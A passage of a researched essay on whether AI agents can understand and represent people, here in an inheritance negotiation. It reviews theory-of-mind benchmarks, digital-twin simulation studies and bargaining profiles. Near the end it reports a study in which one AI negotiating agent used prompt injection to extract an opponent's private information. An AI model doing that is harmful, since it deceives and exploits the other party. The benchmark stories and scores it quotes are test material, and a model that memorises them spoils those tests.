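De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, so that no model could have read them before. They tested four reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. Grok made the only mistake on ordinary Sally-Anne stories, including nested ones. On the 14 altered items, Claude got full marks for ten and nothing for the other four. It got 70% on those ten with its reasoning switched off. The other models also did badly on the four hard items, and the best of them, GPT-5, got half marks on two.

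In one of the four stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look for the flower on the chest. But the flower had been on top of the chest, so Adu would see that it was gone as soon as he came in. Claude's answer looks like one remembered from a slightly different story. De Haan and colleagues think it more likely that the models can't picture the room. Scores from so few stories are rough. But the error would matter to Ana under either explanation, because her dispute will resemble thousands of other inheritance disputes in most respects and differ in a few important ones.

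### Knowing what someone believes and using it

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested language models with three kinds of question about 1,147 two-sentence stories, and they have since extended the tests to GPT-5. In one story, Mary takes a sealed can of mouldy crisps to the supermarket till. The questions are whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

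| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether that was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 almost always answered correctly that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but more often than not it judged her unreasonable for buying the crisps. Its score on that judgment was well below 50%, which is too low to come from guessing. The most likely explanation is that the model judges Mary by what the reader knows. Ana's agent could make the same mistake with Ben. Its profile mentions her loan, so it may treat his wish to wait until September as callous even though nobody has told him about the loan.

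Reminding a model of its own answer about what the character knows helps a lot. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 96.9% on behaviour and 84.1% on judgment, though GPT-4o reached only 42.2% on judgment. A general instruction to think step by step helped less. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying it. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control. It didn't consider that the neighbour can't see the snake.

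Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked whether models lack the ability to follow another person's point of view or merely fail to use it. On the same stories, the small model Llama-3.1-8B identified what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%, so much of the failure can be corrected. Showing the model solved examples raised that accuracy to 66.0% but lowered its judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%. The size of the gap also depends on the set-up, since Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% for knowledge and 38.5% for behaviour with a model of the same name.

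Predicting what someone will do is still not the same as responding well to it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. (By this definition, even SimpleToM's question about what Mary will do is literal.) They measure the functional kind by regret, the reward an agent misses by not making the best response to its partner:

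Regret = Σ (r\*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is what the agent earned in round t, and r\*ₜ is what the best strategy against that partner would have earned.

In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a player who always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, a player who always chooses paper earns 1 point a round. A player who mixes the three moves evenly averages 0, which is 1 point a round below the best possible score. This shortfall is called regret. Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time and still had a regret of 0.971 per round. If it had acted on its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.048. A later model, Llama-3 70B, had a regret of 0.238 even when it was told the opponent's actual next move, while a simple program that learned from the results of earlier rounds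 had a regret of 0.083.

Riemer and colleagues accept that mixing moves at random has some merit between adversaries, because no opponent can exploit it. But suppose Ben's agent lowers its price whenever Ana's agent waits a day. If Ana's agent has noticed this pattern and still accepts the first offer, Ana gains nothing from its insight into Ben's side.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Reasoning models have narrowed parts of this gap. In Riemer and colleagues' tests, a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of only 0.074 against an opponent who never changed moves. Results were erratic when the partner reacted to what the model did, as a negotiator would. The model beat the simple program in a coordination game, lost clearly at rock, paper, scissors, and did very badly in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. In that game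 it predicted 88.9% of its partner's moves but had a regret of 4.789 per round, compared with the program's 0.248.

More reasoning doesn't reliably help with stories either. De Haan and colleagues found that reasoning made Claude more robust, but *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models generally did no better than comparable non-reasoning models. Pushing OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason longer lowered their scores. DeepSeek-R1 did much better on questions about nested beliefs when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, which suggests it had been comparing options instead of following the story.

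The most demanding test is Juneja, Lu and colleagues' *EnactToM* (2026), which puts small teams of agents in a simulated house. Each agent knows things the others don't, can enter only some rooms, and can send only a few messages. The researchers first check that agents can finish each task when every agent knows everything, so the remaining failures should come from handling information badly. On the hard set, none of the seven models, including GPT-5.4, completed any task on all three attempts. On average, they correctly answered 45% of direct questions about what other agents knew.

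Those two figures aren't quite comparable, because one requires three successes in a row. On single attempts, the models completed 3% to 8% of the hard tasks, so a large gap remains. But Juneja and colleagues generated the hard set mostly from examples that models had already failed to complete, so low completion rates are unsurprising. On the standard set, the gap was reversed, as Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% of its attempts but answered only 27.5% of the questions about knowledge. The benchmark is good evidence that the two skills are separate, but poor evidence of how much they differ in ordinary work.

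How the agents failed may be more useful to Ana than their scores. In 37 of the 40 failures the researchers examined, the agents mishandled information. Some held back a fact until their partner had acted on a wrong guess. Others announced their private goals so early that partners could block them. Ana's agent would make the second mistake if it immediately told Ben's side that she must have her money by March.

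Models newer than GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 may do better, but improvement hasn't been steady. The older o1-preview beat GPT-5 on both of SimpleToM's harder questions. Anyone choosing an agent now could test it on a few invented disputes and check separately its account of what the other person knows, its prediction of what they will do, and its response.

### The facts a story supplies

An agent could pass all these tests and still know almost nothing about Ana. The Sally story includes all the facts readers need, and they can assume that Sally wants her marble. An equivalent story about Ana would have to mention that she has changed her mind about the piano. Given that fact, a model could probably predict that she would object to losing the piano, but her profile doesn't mention her change of mind.

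Test stories also depend on wishes that nearly everyone shares, such as not wanting mouldy crisps. Gu and colleagues generated 3,600 stories and kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all considered valid, including the character's likely next action. This filtering is sensible because a test needs right answers, but it tends to remove situations in which reasonable people would act differently, which are the ones people quarrel about.

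Test stories are sometimes ambiguous. In one of de Haan and colleagues' stories, a boy is cleaning the kitchen when a packet of flour bursts everywhere. His father walks in and says how clean everything is. Claude and Grok both considered sarcasm, then decided that the father hadn't noticed the flour yet. They lost marks, although the researchers concede that this reading makes some sense. If Ben texts "Take whatever you want", he may be generous or furious, and an agent that has only the message can't tell which, however good it is with stories.

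People's minds also change, and models have trouble tracking these changes. Saxena and colleagues used a test called DynToM, in which characters' mental states shift from scene to scene and each question has seven or eight possible answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 19.7% without solved examples and 32.6% with them. Larger models may do better, but any model needs some record of a change to track it.

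### Imagining a view and asking for it

People face the same shortage of facts, and they commonly try to make up for it by imagining the other person's point of view. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described several experiments on this strategy to 336 people, and about 68% expected it to make predictions more accurate. Across 24 experiments, with tasks ranging from reading faces to guessing a partner's favourite activities, the researchers found no consistent benefit, and if anything, accuracy fell slightly.

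Their 25th experiment compared imagining a partner's point of view with asking about it, in 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors received no special instructions. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that person. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about all the statements, only the even-numbered ones, or only the odd-numbered ones.

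| Preparation | Exact matches out of 20 | Average error, in scale points | Matches the predictors expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.90 | 1.46 | 12.60 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 3.95 | 1.71 | 13.48 |
| Asking about half the statements | 7.43 (even), 6.35 (odd) | 1.15 (even), 1.21 (odd) | 14.45 (even), 13.53 (odd) |
| Asking about all the statements | 8.60 | 0.88 | 14.80 |

Asking about everything cut the average error by 40%, while imagining increased it by 17%. The predictors' confidence ratings were about the same whether they had asked, imagined or done neither, and on average they expected more than twice as many exact matches as they got.

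The people who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. On the rest, they were no more accurate than people who had asked nothing. Eyal and colleagues had chosen statements that were unrelated to one another, so answers to related questions would have carried over better. Still, if Ana's interview covered money and family but not the piano, her agent should ask her about an offer involving the piano rather than assume the interview prepared it for one.

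The wording of the question matters too. Even people who had asked about everything matched fewer than half of the ratings exactly, partly because they had to turn a conversation into numbers. The agent will learn more from "Would you give up the piano for a sale by 31 March?" than from "How do you feel about the piano?"

An agent still needs to ask Ana what she thinks, even if it has been told to see things from her point of view. Such prompts can help in story tests, where the facts are in the text and the model only has to work out who knows what. Saxena and colleagues found that one of these prompts raised a small model's score on a set of stories from 40.5% to 45.6%. But the prompt adds no facts about Ana, and it may make a guess sound more like her. Eyal and colleagues measured overconfidence in people, but language models have calibration problems too, so an agent's confidence is a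 bad reason to skip the question.

Eyal and colleagues acknowledge that people, when asked, may not know their own minds or tell the truth. Ana has little reason to mislead her own agent, but Ben has more reason to exaggerate how much the piano means to his daughter. Ana's agent should therefore ask him too and give his answer less weight.

### Passing for a member of the other side

The ideological Turing test uses real convictions instead of invented stories. In the original Turing test, judges try to tell a computer from a person. In the economist Bryan Caplan's version, judges try to tell sincere believers in a view from someone who rejects it but pretends to hold it. If people who hold the view can't spot the impostor, the impostor presumably understands it well.

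Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an experiment in which supporters of each American party posed as supporters of the other, and people from both parties tried to pick out the fakes. Both sides passed, so political opponents can know each other's arguments well enough to imitate them and still disagree.

According to Harvey (2025), in *Anthropic*, Anthropic has trained its Claude models to pass the test by describing political views accurately, and has compared six models for political bias. An even-handed model would make a better mediator. But a low bias score doesn't show that conservatives or socialists would mistake the model's words for those of one of their own. Establishing that requires human judges.

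Even a model that fooled every judge would only have shown that it can speak for a group. Suppose that 70 out of 100 people who want to sell an inherited flat quickly would give up a piano to do so. If the model says "It's only a piano, let the girl have it" on behalf of each of them, it will sound authentic every time but misrepresent 30 of them. Because the judges only decide whether some seller might say this, their verdict doesn't show whether Ana would, which is what she needs to know.

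Training a model to convince such judges could even make it a worse representative, because real people hold odd combinations of views. Ana is short of money and in a hurry, yet she might refuse €5,000 for an instrument she hasn't played in years. A panel of other sellers could take that refusal for a mistake by someone pretending to be one of them, so a model rewarded for fooling the panel would learn to leave it out. To test whether an agent can speak for Ana, we have to ask her whether she agrees with what it said.

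## Building a model of one person and testing its predictions

Ana may agree with what her agent says about her because it knows her well, or because almost anyone would accept the same statements. To tell the difference, she can answer some questions in private, then compare how well her agent and an agent that knows nothing about her predict her answers. Researchers who build digital twins run this kind of test on hundreds of people at a time. Their results show where a profile improves the predictions and where it adds almost nothing.

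### The procedure

The builder first chooses what goes into the profile. Demographics such as age, gender and political party take a minute to collect, and a paragraph of self-description takes only a little longer. A survey of several hundred questions or a long interview takes about two hours. An interview lets people bring up things no survey designer thought to ask about.

Before running the model, the builder sets aside some of the person's answers as a test. The profile must not reveal those answers. If the test asks whether Ana has debts and her interview mentions a loan, a correct prediction shows only that the model can extract information from the interview.

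The builder next chooses between prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting puts the profile in the language model's input without changing the model. Fine-tuning trains the model further, typically on other people's profiles and answers, so that it learns how profiles relate to answers. Either way, the builder compares the model's predictions with the held-back answers and with the predictions of a rule that ignores the individual. About two weeks later, the person answers the same questions again to show how settled their first answers were.

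### What a long interview adds

Park and colleagues did all of this with 1,052 American adults in the summer of 2024. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours. It asked 99 scripted questions about their life story, family, work, health, money and politics, and made up around 80 follow-up questions as it went. Participants then filled in a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and living conditions. They also played five games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

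The researchers first simulated these people with OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the version of November 2026, they rebuilt the simulations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and got these results:

| Profile | Survey answers matched | Personality (correlation) | Error in money games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Survey | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
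| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

The personality figures are correlations across the five traits of one person at a time, which is the more flattering way to calculate them.

Always picking the most common answer would have matched 59.3% of the survey answers, so the self-written paragraph added almost nothing there. That should worry anyone who sets up an agent with a short "about me" text. The example paragraph in the paper mentions living in New York, liking sports and nature, and valuing family and friends, which is true of many people.

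Interviews and surveys did equally well overall, but interviews were better for facts about people's lives and surveys were better for most attitudes. Using both improved accuracy in every part of the survey.

To keep the interviews from giving away the survey answers, Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairings of a survey question with an interview question and dropped 27 survey questions that the interview had more or less asked already. With those questions left in, the interview simulations would have scored 72.4% instead of 69.4%.

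When the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 of the interviews, it found that they still stated the answer to about 10% of the remaining survey questions, and stated or implied the answer to 41%. Some of the implied answers were nearly certain. For example, a participant who has been on disability benefits for 17 years doesn't have a supervisor at work. Others were guesses based on the type of person, such as guessing that a participant who called themselves very liberal opposes the death penalty. The interviews stated or implied 70% of the answers about facts and behaviour but only about 25% of those about political, social and moral attitudes. Ana's loan is a fact that her emails probably state outright. Her attachment to the piano is more like an attitude, and the agent would have to guess it from the kind of person she seems to be.

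### Training on other people's answers

Park and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download. They trained it on the interviews, surveys and answers of four fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups to get predictions for everyone. It matched 75.2% of survey answers, compared with 69.0% for the same model without fine-tuning. When they trained it on demographics alone, it matched 62.2%. Training therefore helped mainly when the model had a detailed profile.

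Ana can't get this improvement for her piano. The fine-tuned model was trained on hundreds of other people's answers to the question it was predicting, and nobody has asked hundreds of people about her piano. The relevant result for her is the prompted simulation's 72.8%. The simulation reached that without using anyone else's answers, while a conventional statistical program needed about 840 other people's answers to each question to reach 72.6%.

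### Can the agent tell when it is guessing?

An agent deciding whether to act or ask needs to know how likely it is to be right in that case. Park and colleagues had the simulations of 200 of the participants give a probability for every possible answer to each survey question. With the combined profile, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often those answers were right was 0.0014. That corresponds to a typical gap of about four percentage points, which is very good.

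The simulations that had only demographics were even better calibrated, with a figure of 0.0001, although they knew far less. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score therefore also rewards forecasts that commit themselves to the right answer:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

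Here p is the probability given to an answer, and o is 1 if the person chose that answer and 0 if not. A lower score is better. Park and colleagues compared each simulation's score with that of a forecast that used each answer's share of the whole sample as its probability. Simulations using demographics reduced the error by 3%, those using the interview by 21%, and those using both the interview and survey by 28%.

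So a current model with a detailed profile can give Ana useful probabilities, at least for survey questions like these. Asking it the same question repeatedly can't replace asking for a probability, because an agent can be very consistent and still be wrong. When the researchers ran the combined simulations twice, the simulations gave the same answer 95% of the time, whereas people repeated their own answers 80% of the time.

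### Distortions across a whole group

Other errors only become visible when many simulated people stand side by side. Park and colleagues measured eight that earlier research had reported:

| Distortion | Demographics | Interview and survey | The people themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answers shifted, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Variation between people, relative to the real amount | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
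| Distance between the real and simulated spread of answers, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average strength of the correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of all variation that lies along one dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average strength of the correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of effects in experiments, as a multiple of the real effect | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
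| Hyper-rationality: shift towards the choice that earns most | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

The richer profile closed about half of the gap on the first seven measures but none of it on the last, hyper-rationality. The fine-tuned model did better on most measures but didn't reduce hyper-rationality either.

Several of these problems also affect predictions about a single person. Because the model's answers vary too little, people with unusual views get answers closer to the middle than they would give. The correlations between questions are too strong because the model infers one opinion from another more confidently than real people's opinions justify. For example, it will tend to portray a left-wing voter who owns three guns as someone who owns none.

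The inflated experimental effects matter if an agent simulates the other side to plan its next message. One experiment was about the benefits people see in stepping into a conflict between two friends. The difference between its two conditions was nearly six times as large among the combined simulations as among the participants. If Ana's agent tries two versions of an offer on a simulated Ben, it will probably overestimate how much the wording matters to the real Ben.

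Newer models don't necessarily reduce these errors. Simulations given only demographics kept 94% of the real variation between people with GPT-4o but only 70% with Claude Opus 5.5, although the newer model was more accurate for every kind of profile.

### Choices that cost money

None of the profiles improved predictions of the money games. Within each game, the correlation across participants between the combined simulations' choices and the real ones averaged only 0.11. People's own choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.44.

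In the trust game, a player decides how much money to send to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the recipient decides how much to return. In the public goods game, players put money into a common pot that pays back fifty cents to the contributor for each dollar, while the others in the group benefit too. The simulations' choices in these games and in the prisoner's dilemma become easier to understand next to those of the same model with no profile at all:

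| Choice | People | Interview and survey | Demographics | No profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money sent in the trust game | 68% | 52% | 54% | 50% |
| Share of money put into the pot | 74% | 56% | 56% | 50% |
| Players who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 64% | 70% | 98% | 100% |

In the first two games, two hours of interview and hundreds of survey answers barely changed the model's predictions from its prior. The simulations moved close to the real rate only in the prisoner's dilemma, and even there they could barely predict which people would cooperate.

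"Hyper-rational" is a slightly misleading name for this behavior. It fits the pot game, where players keep more money by contributing less, but not the trust game. Recipients in the trust game returned 47% of the tripled amount on average, so sending everything would have earned the most. The simulations sent less than people did and would have earned less. It is more accurate to say that the model falls back on a moderate default when the profile doesn't indicate how the person would play. No interview stated this directly, and Claude Opus 5.5 found any basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases.

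Fine-tuning cut the average error to 0.24, but mostly by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone. Such an agent would have a respectable error score, but its predictions would not reflect how much Ana in particular would pay to keep the piano.

### Nineteen studies on new subjects

Peng and colleagues, a team of 23 researchers mostly at Columbia University, built their twins from Twin-2K-500, whose participants had spent nearly two and a half hours answering questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and reactions to prices. An earlier test on held-back answers from the same dataset had reported about 72% accuracy, but without checking how well twins with only demographics would do. The Columbia team invited the participants back between April and June 2025 for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The subjects included hiring by algorithm, misinformation, privacy, luxury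 goods and the creativity of ideas. Across 164 outcomes, the twins did as follows:

| Profile | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The difference in accuracy between twins given demographics and twins given the full profile is small enough to be chance, but the full profile did help to rank people. Suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with demographics might say 3 for both, while twins with full profiles might say 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but the twins with full profiles put the two people in the right order. Part of the correlation of 0.197 comes from the set-up. Twins with no personal data reached 0.08 because some participants saw different versions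 of a question and the twins' answers varied with the version.

These main results come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The team also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several Gemini models including Gemini 3 Pro, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments. GPT-4.1, when set to give less random output, reached an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232, and none of these other models did better overall.

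Peng and colleagues found five distortions:

- **Too little individuality.** The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was 0.175 away from that of the model with no personal data, and 0.252 away from the answer of the person it represented.
- **Stereotyping.** Twins with full profiles were closer still to twins with only demographics, at 0.132. They mostly answered as a typical person of that age, education and party would.
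- **Unequal accuracy.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- **Ideological bias.** Twins accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than the people they represented, and were more inclined to believe that others are fair and trustworthy.
- **Hyper-rationality.** On questions with correct answers, such as those about fees and surcharges, twins tended to know everything. They also failed to reproduce the compromise effect, people's tendency to favour an option once it becomes the middle one.

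Twins showed no tendency to stick with a default option in a newly designed experiment, but they showed a strong one in a classic experiment that their training data probably described. A twin that reproduces a well-known psychology result may therefore only be repeating its training data.

### Why the two studies disagree

Rich profiles added 12 percentage points to accuracy in Park and colleagues' study but almost nothing in Peng and colleagues' study. Part of the gap arises because the studies measured accuracy differently. Park and colleagues counted exact matches, while Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, which makes every method look similar. But the gap remains when both studies' results are compared by correlation across people. Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20, while Park and colleagues' combined simulations had a correlation of 0.64 with the participants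 on survey questions with ordered answers. The 0.64 is an estimate based on the attitudes underlying the answers, which makes it somewhat higher than an ordinary correlation, but not by enough to explain the difference.

The type of profile can't explain much either. The Columbia twins were built without interviews, but survey answers alone raised the accuracy of Park and colleagues' agents from 60.4% to 69.3%.

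Claude Opus 5.5 was about four points more accurate than GPT-4o on the General Social Survey. It was more accurate with every profile, including bare demographics, so the combined profile's advantage over demographics barely changed, from 12.1 points with GPT-4o to 12.4 with Claude Opus 5.5. In the Columbia studies, newer models didn't help.

The most convincing explanation is how closely the test questions were related to the profile. When a simulation with survey data predicted someone's view of sex before marriage, it could see that person's view of sex between young teenagers. According to Claude Opus 5.5, the rest of a person's survey answers stated or implied more than half of the answers being predicted. The Columbia twins had to predict opinions about online advertising from personality scores and reasoning puzzles. The money games in Park and colleagues' study also support this explanation,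 because they had little to do with the interviews, and there too the richer profiles no longer helped.

Peng and colleagues tested how much a profile could reveal about a person's answers to their new questions by training a conventional program on both the profiles and other people's answers. Even with 650 people's answers to the question it was predicting, the correlation between its predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29. This suggests that much of the missing information isn't in the profiles, and if so, a better language model couldn't extract it from them. But 650 people is a small training set for so many survey items, so the profiles might allow better predictions than this program made.

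Wang and colleagues suggested the same explanation might apply to their own weak results with these twins, since many of the tasks had no obvious connection to anything in the profiles. They added a study of how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where a person's party should bear directly on their answers. Across both sets of tests, newer models and richer profiles improved some measures but didn't reliably reduce the number of real people a researcher would need to ask.

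The Columbia team's results are easier to check because it published its data and code. Park and colleagues published their code and offer the survey data to academics, but they have not made the interviews public. Three of them have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, although they report that the study's design, data collection and first analyses came earlier. These are reasons to want an independent repeat, but they don't explain the disagreement, because Park and colleagues' own data show the same weakness when the questions are less related to the profile.

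The Columbia result is usually the better guide to a new dispute, because people rarely disagree about something their profile already covers. When they do, the agent can quote the relevant passage without simulating anyone. The exception is when the disputed point is closely related to something in the profile. Ana's emails mention what the loan costs her each month, so her agent may predict her views on the sale date about as well as the interviews predicted survey answers. It may predict her views on the piano only as well as the Columbia twins did, or less well, because the one relevant email is out of date.

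The Columbia studies covered attitudes and judgments, not family quarrels, so the comparison isn't exact. The correlations between the digital twins' answers and people's own were somewhat higher on outcomes related to conflict but lower where people felt pressure to give a respectable answer, and an argument over an inheritance involves both conflict and that pressure.

### Low error with no knowledge of the person

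*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a general population. GPT-4 therefore seemed to have learned something from the posts.

The study then split people by their true scores. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half, and 1.1 for the least open quarter, which is worse than the random draws. Most people in the sample were rather open, so a model that assumes everyone is open will have a low average error but large errors for the people who aren't. Two small models, Gemma and Llama 3.1, averaged an error of only 0.47 without any posts.

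Park and colleagues' newer simulations passed a related test when given the combined profile. On the General Social Survey, they agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a simulation that had no profile 64% of the time. When their answers differed from the no-profile simulation's, they matched the person's 67% of the time. Simulations given only demographics agreed more with the no-profile simulation than with the person. An agent is therefore best tested on questions where its principal's answers are unusual.

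### Is a longer profile better?

Past a certain point, more text adds little to average accuracy. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* found that longer samples of a person's posts didn't systematically reduce error. Peng and colleagues replaced profiles of about 128,000 characters with summaries a tenth as long and got very similar results. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview at random, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. It fell by 0.8 points when they replaced the whole transcript with a bullet-point summary.

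But these averages can mislead someone preparing for a particular dispute. A person's politics or income comes up repeatedly in a two-hour interview, so most of that information survives when four fifths of the text is deleted. If Ana mentions the piano only once, random deletion has an 80% chance of removing it. The average score would barely change, but the agent would lack the fact it needed for the dispute. A summary could also leave out that sentence because it seemed minor.

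The way a profile is organised makes a small difference to prediction accuracy. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, had a language model rewrite the survey answers of 100 people from the Columbia dataset as three-part profiles. The first part covered who the person is and what they know and believe, the second covered how they make decisions, and the third covered what they value, including their budget, attitude to risk and what they had been willing to pay for things. Two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, then predicted held-back answers from either the rewritten profile or the original transcript. The rewritten profile improved accuracy by 1.27 points with one model and 1.19 with the other.

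Ye and colleagues then looked for the cause. The part about values added 1.44 and 1.22 points to profiles that already had the other two parts. Nearly all of that gain came from questions about buying things at a given price. A free-form profile of equal length did worse on those questions with both models. Removing the section headings made no detectable difference, and neither did telling the model that wrote the profile to draw bolder conclusions from the answers.

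The gains are modest and rest on a small sample. Price questions made up a third of the score, and when the researchers gave each of the 17 tasks equal weight, the overall improvement remained statistically significant for only one model. Still, price questions are closer to a negotiation than most survey items. For Ana, the lesson is to add a short section on what matters to her in this dispute and what she would trade for what. "The piano stays in the family, and each month's delay costs me €600" will probably help her agent more than another year of email.

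### Testing one's own agent

Ana can apply the same procedure on a small scale over a couple of evenings. The most important part is comparing the agent with one that has no profile.

1. **Write questions about the dispute.** Include prices, dates and trades, such as "Would you accept €5,000 less to finish by March?" Leave out questions that nearly everyone would answer the same way.
2. **Answer them before seeing any predictions.** Keep the answers out of the profile, and out of any email or document the agent can read.
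3. **Mark what the profile already covers.** For each question, note whether the profile states the answer, implies it or is silent, and score these groups separately. The silent group shows how the agent will cope with surprises.
4. **Run the agent three times over.** Use the full profile, then only age, gender and similar facts, then no profile. Keep the model and the wording of the questions the same.
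5. **Ask for a probability with every answer.** Use these to check whether the agent is well calibrated.
6. **Count the questions on which only one version is right.** Suppose the full-profile agent gets 30 of 40 questions right and the no-profile agent gets 24. If the first alone was right on 9 questions and the second alone on 3, luck would produce a lead at least that large about 7% of the time. With 80 questions and the same proportions, that falls to about 1%.
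7. **Look at the unusual answers.** Pick out the questions where the no-profile agent was wrong about the principal, and see how many the full profile put right. If it corrected few of them, the profile isn't doing much, whatever the overall score.
8. **Check the direction of the mistakes.** An agent that always sets the lowest acceptable price €10,000 too low needs only a correction. One that is too low on some questions and too high on others needs better information.
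9. **Include some choices with real consequences.** A good score on opinions says little about money, so try a few small purchases or trades that the principal will actually carry out.
10. **Answer everything again two weeks later.** Where the principal's own answer has changed, the agent should ask, however well it predicted the first one.
11. **Repeat the test when the model or the profile changes.** A new model can be more accurate on average and still have a different default on the question that matters.

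## Sending agents to bargain for two people

An agent that predicts Ana's answers well can still bargain badly for her, because few surveys or interviews cover what she would do if the talks failed or what she would give up to get something else.

### What a bargaining profile must contain

Ana has told her agent not to go below €290,000. But her walk-away point is the worst deal that still beats no deal, and that depends on what she would do without one. Suppose she would ask a court to order a sale, which would happen a year after March, bring in €270,000 and cost her €8,000 in fees. She would get €119,800, which is her half minus the fees and twelve more months of her loan at €600 a month. A March sale at €280,000 would give her €140,000. An agent that treats €290,000 as a hard limit would turn that down and leave her €20,200 worse off.

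The profile also needs to show how much of one issue Ana would trade for another. She gets half of the sale price, so a month's delay pays off for her if it raises the price by more than €1,200. A September sale at €320,000 would leave her €11,400 better off than a March sale at €290,000, after paying for six more months of the loan, but an agent given only "sell by March" would refuse it. If her lender won't wait past March, no price makes up for the delay, and the profile has to include that deadline.

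A March sale saves Ana €3,600 compared with waiting until September, so giving up the piano to get one makes sense only if the piano is worth less than that to her. She gives no figure in her email, and it would be better for her to supply one than for an agent to estimate it, because simulations are poor at predicting people's choices in games for real money.

Ana also has to consider her relationship with Ben, whom she will see at Christmas whatever happens to the flat. An agent that considers only money might open by threatening to go to court. Ana could tell her agent how much money she would give up to avoid a fight, say €2,000, but limits on tactics are probably easier for an agent to follow. She might rule out threats and any argument about who visited their mother more often. She can also list concessions she wouldn't much mind making, such as letting her niece practise at her place.

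Finally, Ana has to decide what Ben's side may learn. If Ben's agent finds out that delay costs her €600 a month, it can stall until she gives in. If nobody mentions the loan, her hurry may look like greed. Telling her agent to keep the loan secret is a weak safeguard, because the loan is still in the model's input. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) describes a study by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, which covered more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One agent tried to extract private information from its opponent by prompt injection, which means inserting text that the other model will treat as an instruction. It's safer to leave the loan out of the profile and give her agent only the exchange rate of €1,200 a month. Ben's agent could still infer some urgency from the offers it receives.

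### A market without sign-off

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what agents can do with much less information about each person. The company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. In December 2025, Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers went into the agents' instructions.

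For a week, the agents posted listings on the office's Slack, made offers and haggled in ordinary language. They never checked with their owners during the bargaining, and the owners didn't sign off on the deals. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

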